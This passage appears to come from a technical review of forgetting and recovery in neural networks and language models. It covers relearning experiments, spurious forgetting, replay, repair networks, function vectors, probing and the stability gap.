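The extreme case r = 0 makes the result less surprising. A network whose weights are all zero has nothing stored, so training it on one set of random answers can't help it with another. Its new outputs for the other set are as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, and on average they have a larger error than outputting zero would.

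For any other r, though, the network has lost no information. Its outputs are all r times the correct answer, and multiplying every weight by 1/r would make them right again, just as resetting g restored all hundred answers in the first example network. Yet relearning half the items makes the answers to the other half worse, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the other half was gone.

Stone and Jupp speculate that evolution may have favoured forgetting by random drift over decay because, with drift, relearning some items can bring back others. The evidence that this happens in people is mixed. In an experiment by Stone, Hunkin and Hornby, people learned the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard and partly forgot them. After they relearned some of the positions, their memory of the others improved. But a study in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins,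 2001) broadly supports models that predict the opposite.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

The new data determine the direction in which fine-tuning changes the weights, so the change is neither random drift nor uniform decay. In a linear network, the change lies entirely in the span of the new inputs, and its size depends on the network's initial errors on them.

Relearning can therefore raise the expected error on untouched items. Step 5 of the proof averaged over every direction of noise, but fine-tuning on a particular dataset produces a particular change. In the two-weight network, if new training adds (0.8, 0.6) to the original weights (3, 4), relearning item 1 cuts the squared error on item 2 from 0.92 to 0.23. If new training adds (0.8, −0.6) instead, the network still gets item 2 right, and relearning item 1 raises the squared error on item 2 from 0 to 0.23. Both cases would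 be equally likely with random noise, but in fine-tuning the new data determine which one occurs.

Harvey and Stone's experiment suggests that this difference matters in practice, because the improvement was much briefer after new training than after random noise. But directed forgetting doesn't prevent recovery. Hinton and Plaut's network had also forgotten through new training, and relearning a few of its old pairs still helped the rest.

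Steps 2 and 3 of the proof don't depend on the noise being random, so no matter how a linear network forgot, relearning can only remove the damage that lies along the relearned inputs. It will bring back other items if the damage to them lies mostly along those same inputs. In a network with several layers, this overlap also depends on how the network represents the items internally, which training can change.

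When items' representations overlap less, new training should interfere with them less, but relearning some items should also recover less of the others. French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* describes experiments in which Hetherington first trained networks on many items of the same kind as those they would learn later. This nearly eliminated forgetting, and the later items' representations overlapped less. Hinton and Plaut similarly note that, after enough training, networks tend to use separate units for unrelated items. Language models have had an enormous amount of earlier training, so the facts they store may overlap less than Hinton and Plaut's random strings did.

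Although the formula n₁/n doesn't carry over, it suggests how to interpret a large recovery. In a linear network with a billion weights and inputs in random directions, relearning 100 facts after random noise would reduce the error on the others by about one part in ten million. So if a large language model relearns 100 birthdays and hundreds of others come back, it is much more likely that fine-tuning disturbed something the birthdays shared, such as how the model handles questions about dates, and that relearning a few repaired it, than that fine-tuning randomly damaged separate memories.

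## How fast do language models regain what fine-tuning seemed to erase?

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a close version of the birthday test on a language model. They invented 200,000 people and gave each one a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and the employer's city. They started from a model with random weights, so they knew exactly which facts they had trained it on and when.

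### The biography experiment

The training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model read statements about 100,000 of the people for 80,000 steps. One of them gives Curtis Chase Emley's birthday as May 28, 1952.
2. In Task 0, it practised answering questions about the same people, such as when Emley was born. It learned no new facts, only how to give the ones it knew as answers.
3. In Task 1, it practised the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people it had never read about, so it also had to learn their details.

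By the end of Task 0, the model answered nearly every question about the original people correctly, but after 150 steps of Task 1 it got only about 10 percent right. Zheng and colleagues doubted that 150 steps could erase what the model had learned in 80,000. They took copies of the model from many points in training, trained each copy for one pass through half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of Task 1 got nearly 100 percent of the held-out questions right, and copies from the end of Task 1 got 96 percent. Zheng and colleagues called this kind of drop spurious forgetting.

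The score collapsed within 150 steps, but even at the end of Task 1, retraining brought back about 96 percent of the held-out answers. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived because, as in the birthday test, the retraining can't have supplied those answers.

This result is weaker evidence about how easily the model could reach those facts. At six questions per person, half of Task 0 is about 300,000 questions if it covers all 100,000 people, compared with 120,000 in Task 1. A model could probably learn from scratch how to answer questions with that much practice, so the held-out score might be the same whether Task 1 had slightly disturbed that skill or wiped it out. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 questions would show how much retraining the model needs.

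Other results suggest that a model can regain seemingly lost abilities with very little retraining. Ten retraining examples restored a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, and some abilities returned without any old examples. Zheng and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks learned one after another. Its accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during training on a later one. They point out that TRACE's tasks may overlap, so a later task could have retaught part of an earlier one, and they built the biographies to rule this out.

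### What did the model lose?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", a model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They write performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge. A product would fit their results better, because the model kept nearly all its knowledge and still failed about 90 percent of the questions. The outputs of the hundred-question network were also a product, g × aᵢ.

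They looked for this loss in the weights. In the first 150 steps of Task 1, the weights moved in nearly the same space as they had during Task 0, and lowering the error on Task 1 raised the error on Task 0. They concluded that these steps undid what Task 0 had taught. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input.

It's unclear what these steps undid. Both tasks use the same kinds of questions, so the model can't have failed just because it had picked up a different style of answer, such as always replying in code. Task 1 may have disrupted how the model uses a person's name to retrieve the facts it has stored about them. At first it has no stored facts about the new people, so relying less on stored facts may be the quickest way to reduce its error.

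They also offer a mathematical explanation of how outputs can change without losing information. Take one layer with weights W, inputs X and outputs Y = WX. If training changes W by ΔW, the outputs shift by ΔY = ΔW X. Suppose that WᵀΔW = 0. Then every shift is at right angles to every old output:

YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔW X = 0

For example, an old output of (2, 0) might shift by (0, 1) and become (2, 1). The 2 is still there, but later layers tuned to (2, 0) may process the new output incorrectly.

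This shows how spurious forgetting could happen, but there are three reasons to doubt that it describes this model:

- The condition is very strict. If W is an invertible square matrix, only ΔW = 0 satisfies it.
- The near-right angles that they measured are between the Task 0 changes and the later Task 1 changes. By then the score had already collapsed.
- For a stack of layers, they prove only that the shift is nearly at right angles to the main direction of the old outputs. The overlap that this allows can be as large as the whole shift, so the result hardly restricts its direction.

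*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) builds on this work but attributes spurious forgetting to changes in the output layer, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier emphasis on the bottom layers.

### Skills under a wrapper

Two years earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues had found a more concrete version of the same idea in small networks (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). They taught a network to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

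The network learned this shortcut when its pretraining had included very little b-counting. Its accuracy at counting a's collapsed, but if the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 of its neurons restored much of that accuracy. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper" around the old skill.

Reverse fine-tuning then retrained the networks to count a's. If at least a tenth of the counting examples in pretraining had been about b, the skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If almost none had been, relearning took 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had started out counting b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's, so even in the slowest case, the earlier training saved about a third of the steps.

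They also tested small language models that write children's stories. After pretraining the models on stories that included plot twists, they used several procedures to train the twists out, then trained the models to write twists again. Before this retraining, most of the models still wrote twists in 31 to 69 percent of their stories, so the procedures had not fully removed the behavior. Two others wrote them in only 12 percent, the same as a control pretrained without twists, so these two are the fairest to compare with it.

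| Retraining steps | Stories with a twist, two fine-tuned models | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models were ahead at first, but the control caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, which would make the gap at 30 steps just two to four stories. Their measurements of training error are more convincing, because the fine-tuned models' error fell sharply within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the controls never reached.

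The counting experiment shows that fine-tuning can leave a skill intact, making only small changes on top of it, but the training data contained a shortcut that made this solution unusually easy to find. In a related network, removing the shortcut and raising the learning rate changed how the network computed its answers. These experiments therefore don't show that fine-tuning in general leaves old skills intact.

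### Relearning one fact at a time

Zhou asked a narrower question about how much a model's earlier learning helps it relearn a single fact. The experiment with Myrorak and zoridium used 576 invented facts and a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Zhou used 384 of the facts to settle the method and kept the other 192 for the final measurements.

Some copies of the model had learned the right answer (the learned history), and others had seen the name and the answer only separately (the control). A third set had learned a wrong answer, such as queltrium (the wrong-answer history). Zhou rotated the facts through the histories so that an easy fact couldn't favour one history. All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps, each copy trained on two sentences that stated the correct fact, and Zhou then tested it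 with differently worded prompts.

The main measure is the log-odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability among the eight possible answers. Zhou averaged the gain in log-odds after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The learned history gained 0.177 nats (natural-log units) more than the control. This multiplies the odds by about 1.19, enough to raise a probability of 50 percent to 54 percent. The advantage appeared in all three repetitions, at 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162. Measured in probability, the advantage peaked after about two updates and had almost vanished by the sixteenth.

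Zhou also converted this into training time. Facts that the model had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90 percent. With the learned history, facts reached that level about 0.69 updates sooner than with the control, a saving of about 18 percent of the updates needed to learn a new fact. These figures are rough because Zhou tested the model only after two and four updates and interpolated between them.

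The control rules out familiarity with the names, answers and format alone as the explanation. All the copies also trained on the same stream, so a general change in learning speed should have affected them equally.

The wrong-answer history, which included practice on the same question, had an average advantage over the control of −0.002 nats, or almost zero. Practice may still have helped, because having learned "queltrium" could make "zoridium" harder to learn and cancel the benefit. For the same reason, Zhou treats the learned history's lead over the wrong-answer history, 0.171 nats, as an upper limit.

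A bigger problem is that the model had only partly forgotten the facts. When relearning began, the model with the learned history still favoured the right answer by about 0.4 nats more than the control did, a head start more than twice as large as the advantage in relearning. Measuring gains removes the head start, but a model that starts higher might also gain at a different rate. Zhou corrected for the starting level in two ways, and the advantage remained positive in every repetition. Both corrections depend on having enough facts from the two histories with similar starting levels.

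Zhou had planned to avoid this problem by comparing models with different histories only once they behaved equivalently. One requirement was that the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer probabilities fall below 0.03, but it never fell below about 0.042. The target turned out to be too strict, because even models with the same history and different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average.

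Trying to force deeper forgetting didn't help either. Training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate cut the gap in log-odds to about 0.09, but only by damaging the models so much that those with either training history answered at random.

The 18 percent saving measures something different from the 96 percent in the biography experiment, which is the share of held-out answers that returned without being taught again. Zhou taught the answer itself, and even a new fact took only about four updates, so there was little room for savings. The model had also learned each fact from just a few sentences, so there may have been less to preserve. A larger model or a different kind of training could give quite different savings.

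### Old facts that lose to new ones

A language model can also fail because it gives the wrong stored fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They either repeated each fact in two fixed formats or used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

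After the twentieth fact, a model with 4 billion weights answered 46 percent of the questions about the first nineteen correctly if it had learned from varied examples, but only 1 percent if it had learned from repeated statements. What mattered was how it learned the later facts. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact and then ten more:

| How the model learned the original fact | Correct after ten repeated-statement facts | Correct after ten varied-example facts |
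|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The comparison didn't control for how far each kind of training moved the weights, and repeated statements moved them further. So the variety of the examples may matter less than it appears to from the table.

They also looked for traces of facts when the model now answered every question about them incorrectly. There were 54 such cases after training on repeated statements. In each, they measured the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating the fact. Learning the fact had raised this log-probability, and a median of 69 percent of the increase remained. Just over two-thirds of the model's wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later.

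A fact can keep this much of its rise in log-probability and still be less likely than a newer one. Suppose learning a fact raised the log-probability of its sentence by 10 nats, and 6.9 of them remain. The sentence is still about 1,000 times as likely as before the model learned it, but 22 times less likely than at its peak, so a newer fact that is still near its peak could easily be more likely.

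This is only indirect evidence that the old fact is still stored, because O'Neill and colleagues scored one sentence per fact and ran no relearning test. The sentence about zorvathine might also have stayed likely partly because training had made strange claims about invented things more likely in general. Comparing it with similar sentences that the model never learned would help settle this. The models also got worse at general knowledge and arithmetic, so some of their failures may reflect broader damage.

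They also tried to make each new update overlap less with earlier ones. This didn't clearly improve accuracy on the harder questions about old facts, which was 46.7 percent with the method and 44.4 percent without it. However, the overlap they measured was already below 1 percent, so there was little to remove.

A model can have trouble recalling a fact it has learned even before any later training. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights learned facts in a plain question-and-answer format. It answered 78 percent of reworded questions correctly in that format, but only 30 percent in chat format. When the prompt included the fact, it answered 80 percent correctly. A researcher who tested the model only in chat format would badly underestimate what it had learned.

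### Preventing the loss

Methods that prevent the failure can test an explanation of it, but they can't show what a failing model still stores because, unlike recovery tests, they don't start with one. Zheng and colleagues argue that changes in the bottom layers build up through the layers above. If so, freezing the bottom layers should help prevent the failure. They tested this and several other methods on the biographies, and the model learned Task 1 almost perfectly with all the methods in the table.

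| Method used during Task 1 | Task 0 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Penalty on changing weights that seem important for Task 0 | 13% |
| Replay of questions and answers generated by the model | 19% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 77% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 81% |

Freezing the bottom layers prevented only a little over a third of the drop, but it worked much better than the other methods that don't need old data, which supports the idea that these layers matter. Freezing too many layers can do harm. In a test on editing a model's facts, freezing one layer after the first batch of edits raised the success rate from 62 to 71 percent, but freezing three lowered it to 56 percent.

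Replay did best, but even replaying half of the old data left the model well below the 96 percent it reached after retraining. The comparison isn't quite fair, because replay has to preserve the old answers while the model learns new ones, whereas the recovery test measures only the old answers. The retraining may also have damaged what the model had just learned.

Replaying the model's own questions and answers did poorly, probably because many of them were wrong. The model generated 24,000 question-answer pairs, and nearly half appeared to be made up. Even if all of them had been correct, they would have covered at most 4 percent of Task 0's roughly 600,000 questions.

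Self-generated replay worked far better for Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and let it generate text. The training then minimises

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_new is the error on the new data, L_replay measures how well the model keeps to the old copy's predictions on the generated text, and λ sets how much this counts. A small model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn lost each earlier skill completely without replay, but kept all of them with it.

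Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get text for replay, they prompted the model with only the marker that opens a document, and it generated text such as abstracts of medical trials and Python programs. Replay almost entirely prevented the fall in the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge.

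Much of the difference between these results and the biography experiment is probably due to the kind of knowledge involved. A sample of generated text can cover skills and common knowledge that a model uses constantly, but it will miss most of 600,000 unrelated facts. Marek and colleagues also matched the old copy's full set of probabilities for each next word, which gives a steadier signal than training on single generated answers.

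Replay fails when a model has no room left. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion words and word fragments, which nearly filled it. When they then trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty for changing its old predictions. A model of the same size with much less pretraining could learn Spanish without this loss. Forgetting in an almost full model is therefore more likely to mean that the stored knowledge is gone, although they didn't test this by relearning. Most of their experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, so it's unclear how often larger models run out of room.

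### Repairing a model afterwards

Retraining on old examples changes the weights again, which may undo some of the new learning. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned model as it is and attach a small network beside it, about 0.13 percent of its size. This side network reads the model's activations and computes a correction c to its final ones, h:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) c

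A gate λ(x) sets how much of the correction to apply, based on the prompt x. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for the newly learned specialised task, so that the model keeps its new skill.

Tang and colleagues train such a side network for each of nine fine-tuned models. They then train a hypernetwork, which produces the side network's weights from a description of how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on 150 general prompts. For a newly fine-tuned model, the hypernetwork produces a side network to repair it in one pass, with no further training and no examples from the new task. The new model must come from the same pretrained model as the original nine.

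They tested this on versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on three tasks not used to train the hypernetwork. The repaired models reached 93.4 percent of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5 percent of their performance on the new tasks. But the fine-tuned models scored about 82 percent of the original average before the repair, so the repair closed about 62 percent of the gap.

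Some of the improvement is probably new learning. Tang and colleagues trained the side networks on general questions with correct answers, and one of the Qwen models had lost almost nothing in fine-tuning. Its average score was 63.3 originally, 63.1 after fine-tuning and 66.7 after the repair. On one benchmark, it scored 51.4 originally, 59.9 after fine-tuning and 70.4 after the repair. Gains above the original scores can't be recovered knowledge in the ordinary sense.

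HyperRepair may be useful even if it partly teaches the model, but its scores don't measure how much knowledge the fine-tuned model had kept. One could estimate the teaching effect by training a side network in the same way for the original model, which has forgotten nothing, and measuring how much the original model improves.

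## What do changed prompts and internal probes recover?

Retraining changes a model's weights, and a side network adds new ones. Researchers can also look for lost abilities in the fine-tuned model as it is, either by changing the prompt or by training a probe on its activations.

### Guessing the wrong task

Prompts usually leave something unsaid. A model that reads "hot:" might answer with the opposite, with a translation or with a definition. One theory is that a language model infers the task from the prompt and then carries it out, and that fine-tuning mainly disturbs the inference. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, credit this task-inference hypothesis to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024). They write the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as an average over possible tasks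 θ, weighted by how probable the model considers each task:

P(y | x) = Σ P(θ | x) × P(y | x, θ)

Suppose there are only two tasks, an old one and a new one. The model answers a question from the old task correctly with probability 0.9 if it uses its procedure for the old task, and with probability 0.1 if it uses its procedure for the new task.

| | Weight on the old task | Probability of the right answer |
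|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| After fine-tuning, with a prompt that points to the old task | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74 |

Damage to the old procedure could also have caused the fall to 0.18. If the weight on the old task were still 0.95, that procedure would now succeed only about 18 percent of the time, and no prompt that only points to the right task could do better. So if a changed prompt brings the answer back, that favours the task-inference explanation. The hypothesis also predicts that prompts least like the fine-tuning data should work best, because fine-tuning has had the least influence on how the model interprets them. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Kotha and colleagues restored lost capabilities with a different prompt.

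The formula can also explain why scores collapse suddenly. Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer, and the new procedure favours some wrong answer as strongly as the old one favours the right one. The model then switches to the wrong answer as soon as the weight on the old task drops below 0.5. If the weight is the same for every question, a shift from 0.55 to 0.45 takes the score from 100 percent to zero. The loss of task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described could be such a shift.

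*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies forgetting with an artificial language whose grammar rules are known. Fine-tuning on text that avoided some of the rules quickly stopped the model from generating text that used them. But when a prompt already contained text built with those rules, the model could still interpret it and predict what was allowed to come next. The prompt in effect served as a cue that the old rules applied.

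### A signal that selects the task

Jiang and colleagues looked for the model's guess about the task in its activations. They used a method for extracting a "function vector", a list of numbers that represents a task inside a model. It relies on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one:

1. Give the model prompts with worked examples of the task, and record the average output of each head at the last word.
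2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model usually fails. Then replace the output of one head at a time with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Take the ten heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector.

Researchers fine-tuned four open chat models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, on sequences of new tasks. When a model's score on an old task fell, the function vector for that task usually moved away from its original value, and when the score recovered, the vector tended to move back. In one sequence, the vector's similarity to its original value accounted for 87 percent of the variation in scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage.

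Jiang and colleagues tested whether the vector causes the change in score by altering the activations while the model was answering. Adding the old task's vector, taken from the original model, raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points in one set of tests. In one case, subtracting the vector of the most recently learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

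The subtraction is more convincing than the addition because it adds nothing from the original model. A single vector can't contain the answers to a whole benchmark, so the addition doesn't simply supply the lost knowledge either. But the added vector might help any model, including one that has forgotten nothing. Adding it to the original model would show how much it helps without any forgetting. Jiang and colleagues also report only the best result from the five layers they tried. Trying random vectors of the same length at those layers would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best one. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* includes a similar control for its edits to the weights, in which removing a random direction of the same size left recall unchanged.

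Jiang and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by penalising changes in these heads' outputs during fine-tuning. A second training term kept the model's answers close to those it gives when the task's vector is added. For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the two together raised average scores on general tasks by 5.4 points without worked examples and 17.5 points with them, compared with the same training methods alone. This fits their explanation, but almost anything that keeps a model close to its earlier state should reduce forgetting somewhat.

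### What a failed prompt leaves open

The same experiments show how misleading a single prompt can be. Here are the HellaSwag scores of the Llama 2 model before and after it learned a sequence of classification tasks:

| | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 47.4 | 24.2 |

With five examples, the fine-tuned model did about as well as random guessing among four endings. The same weights scored 47.4 without the examples, so a researcher who used only the five-example prompt might wrongly conclude that the ability was gone. Harmon and colleagues saw the opposite with the coding versions of Qwen2.5, where worked examples removed much of the apparent forgetting. So it's hard to know in advance which prompt will recover an old ability.

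Sometimes a model seems to have lost an ability because of the kind of answer it has to write. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all twelve models fine-tuned to reason in Greek lost about 3 percentage points on a common-sense test. The paper attributes the drop to a change in how the models express the ability when they write long answers, although it looked like ordinary catastrophic forgetting.

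When one prompt fails to recover knowledge, another may still succeed. Failure with many different prompts is more informative, but trying many also raises the chance that one will score well by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the best prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

### What a successful prompt may add

A prompt can also succeed by supplying part of the answer. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes giving models the start of a correct worked solution and letting them finish it. With enough of the solution, the models could return to their earlier scores. But on tasks where forgetting seemed complete, even a model with 13 billion weights needed the first 40 percent. The paper includes the caveat that in such cases the models may just be using the steps they were given.

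The control is a model that never learned the task and gets the same prompt. If it does as well as the fine-tuned model, the answer came from the prompt and general ability. If the fine-tuned model does clearly better, it has probably kept something about the task.

A prompt may also help without revealing anything about the answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models still followed a formatting instruction while doing another task. Compliance fell by an average of 6 to 10 percent, depending on the model. A more prominent reminder nearly eliminated the drop, and in most cases compliance rose above its level without the extra task. The models weren't fine-tuned between the two tests, so the reminder can't have restored anything that training had hidden.

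To measure this effect, researchers can give the new prompt to the original model too. Suppose a reminder raises the fine-tuned model's score from 40 to 60 percent and the original model's from 70 to 85. The original model gains 15 points without having forgotten anything, so only about 5 of the fine-tuned model's 20 points look like recovery. This comparison is unreliable if the original model already scores close to 100 percent, because it has little room to improve.

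### Reading the answer from inside

Probes don't depend on finding the right prompt. If a probe trained on some old examples can correctly classify other old examples, the activations still distinguish the old categories, even if the network's output no longer does.

This can happen because the output layer depends on each piece of information being in a particular place. If training only changed the order of the numbers that the last hidden layer passes on, the output layer would apply its weights to the wrong numbers and the network would fail. All the information would still be there, and a newly trained output layer could read it perfectly. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use this example to argue that a network's representation can change completely without losing anything useful.

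They tested the idea on a network that learned to sort photographs into five categories and then into five others. After the second task, its accuracy on the first had fallen from about 85 to 64 percent. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, had already compared the activations before and after the second task in the same set-up, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had found that the later layers changed most and that resetting those layers to their old weights restored much of the first task. Davari and colleagues added probes at each stage:

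| Stage of the network | Similarity of activations | Probe accuracy before second task | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| Fourth | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| Fifth | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| Sixth (last) | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% |

At the last stage, the activations barely resembled the originals, but the probe lost only 5.7 points. The gap can be even larger after many tasks. In another experiment, a network learned ten tasks in a row, each with ten categories. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82 to 21 percent, while a probe at the end still reached 65 percent.

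How much knowledge researchers find also depends on which layers they search. *BERTnesia* (2021) searched every layer of the early language model BERT for facts and counted a fact as forgotten only if no layer of the fine-tuned model could still give the correct answer. This avoids mistaking a change in the last layer for a loss, but a lucky answer in any layer would also count as knowledge. Running the same search on a model that was never taught the facts would show how often that happens.

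### How much of this is memory?

The first row of the table shows a problem with probes. A probe on the first stage reached 63.5 percent, about as much as the whole network after the second task, while guessing among five categories would give 20 percent. The first stage of an image network responds mostly to simple features such as edges and colours, so the probe probably learned much of the task from features that almost any image network has.

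Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that studies of probes have therefore made forgetting look too mild. They measure how much of what a network gained from learning a task it later loses:

relative forgetting = (score just after learning − later score) / (score just after learning − score just before learning)

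Suppose a probe scores 60 percent before the network learns a task, 75 percent just after and 62 percent later. The probe has lost 13 of the 15 points it gained when the network trained on the task, so relative forgetting is 87 percent. If the score for the network's own output rises from 20 to 75 percent and then falls to 27, it loses 48 of the 55 points it gained, which is also 87 percent. The output's drop is much larger in points only because the probe's score started so much higher.

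Hess and colleagues trained networks on 19 image tasks in sequence. Except for the first few tasks, later training wiped out nearly all of what a network had gained from a task, as measured by probes as well as by the output. To explain the exceptions, they trained a comparison network on the same sequence with one task left out, then trained a probe on it for the missing task. As training went on, the gap between the two networks' probes shrank to almost nothing, which means the comparison network had learned nearly as much that was useful for the missing task from the other tasks alone.

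This is the never-exposed control applied to probes, and it considerably weakens the case that image networks keep specific memories of old tasks. The first network may have kept the shared features throughout, rather than losing everything and relearning them, but the control shows that a high probe score alone is poor evidence of memory. Random birthdays avoid this problem because a network can't learn them from other tasks.

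### How much old data does the output need?

Probes can also make recovery look easier than it is, because researchers usually train them on all the old training data, which may no longer be available. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) asked how much old data a network has to replay during later training to protect its features and its output. They call a fall in probe accuracy "deep forgetting" and a fall in output accuracy "shallow forgetting".

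A small amount of replay prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more. The gap between the two closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output layer. Networks pretrained on a large collection of images showed almost no deep forgetting. Hess and colleagues argue that this may be because the networks' general features were already good enough for the old tasks.

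Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to long training on a few stored images, which teaches the network to give all the stored images of one category nearly the same activations. Suppose the stored images of cats all end up at the point (1, 0) and those of dogs at (−1, 0). The rules "cat if the first number is positive" and "cat if the sum of the two numbers is positive" both sort them perfectly. Other cat images are more spread out, and one might land at (1, −2), which only the first rule classifies correctly. The stored images give the network no basis for choosing between the rules, even though the features still separate cats from dogs.

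Stored images also tend to end up too far from the centre, which misplaces the boundary further. Lanzillotta and colleagues built a classifier from the true averages and spread of each category, then replaced these with estimates from the stored images. Each replacement lowered the classifier's accuracy.

They also offer a theory of how deep forgetting happens without replay. Late in training, the features that distinguish the old categories lie in directions that the new task doesn't use, so its gradients don't change them. These features fade mainly because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the average signal for an old category shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which they used for one of their networks, the signal would take about 69,000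 steps to halve. The theory describes only the final phase of training, but much of the forgetting probably begins in the early steps.

With replay, they prove that the old categories never become completely inseparable, however few examples the network stores. Their measure of separation is the squared distance between two categories' averages divided by the total spread within them. In the long run it stays proportional to

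π² / (1 − π)²

where π is the share of the ideal, tightly clustered structure that the old categories keep, which grows with the number of stored examples. This expression equals 1 when π is 0.5 but only about 0.012 when π is 0.1. The proof therefore promises little for very small amounts of replay, and the evidence that these are enough comes from the experiments.

The stored examples might be more useful after training than during it. Davari and colleagues kept five images per category out of training. After training, they averaged the network's activations on these images for each category and assigned every test image to the category with the nearest average. This gave 48 percent accuracy on the first of the ten tasks, compared with 21 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. They had also trained this network with a different error measure, which pulls images of the same category together,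 so the stored images may not explain the whole improvement. Replaying five images per category throughout training did slightly better, at 52 percent, but took about twice as much computation.

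## Why can old facts return while training continues on new data alone?

In the cases so far, old knowledge usually came back because researchers retrained the network, changed the prompt or looked inside it. Sometimes it comes back without any of these, while the training that caused the forgetting continues.

### The stability gap

Researchers used to test a network on its old tasks only after it had finished learning a new one. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested image networks after every training step. Although the networks replayed stored examples of the old tasks, their accuracy on those tasks dropped sharply whenever a new task began, then partly recovered. De Lange and colleagues call this the stability gap.

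Infrequent tests miss brief drops in accuracy on old tasks. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. Its lowest accuracy on old digits averaged 73 percent when tested after every step, but 91 percent when tested every 100 steps. The drop is also larger when the tasks are less alike. In another experiment, each new task showed the same digits rotated further. The lowest accuracy averaged 94 percent with rotations of 10 degrees and 69 percent with rotations of 80 degrees.

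A network trained with replay follows the sum of two gradients, one from the new examples and one from the stored ones. When a new task begins, the network has just finished learning the old ones, so the gradient from the stored examples is close to zero. For the first few steps, the new examples alone determine how the weights change. These changes raise the error on the stored examples, which increases their gradient until the network relearns the old tasks through replay.

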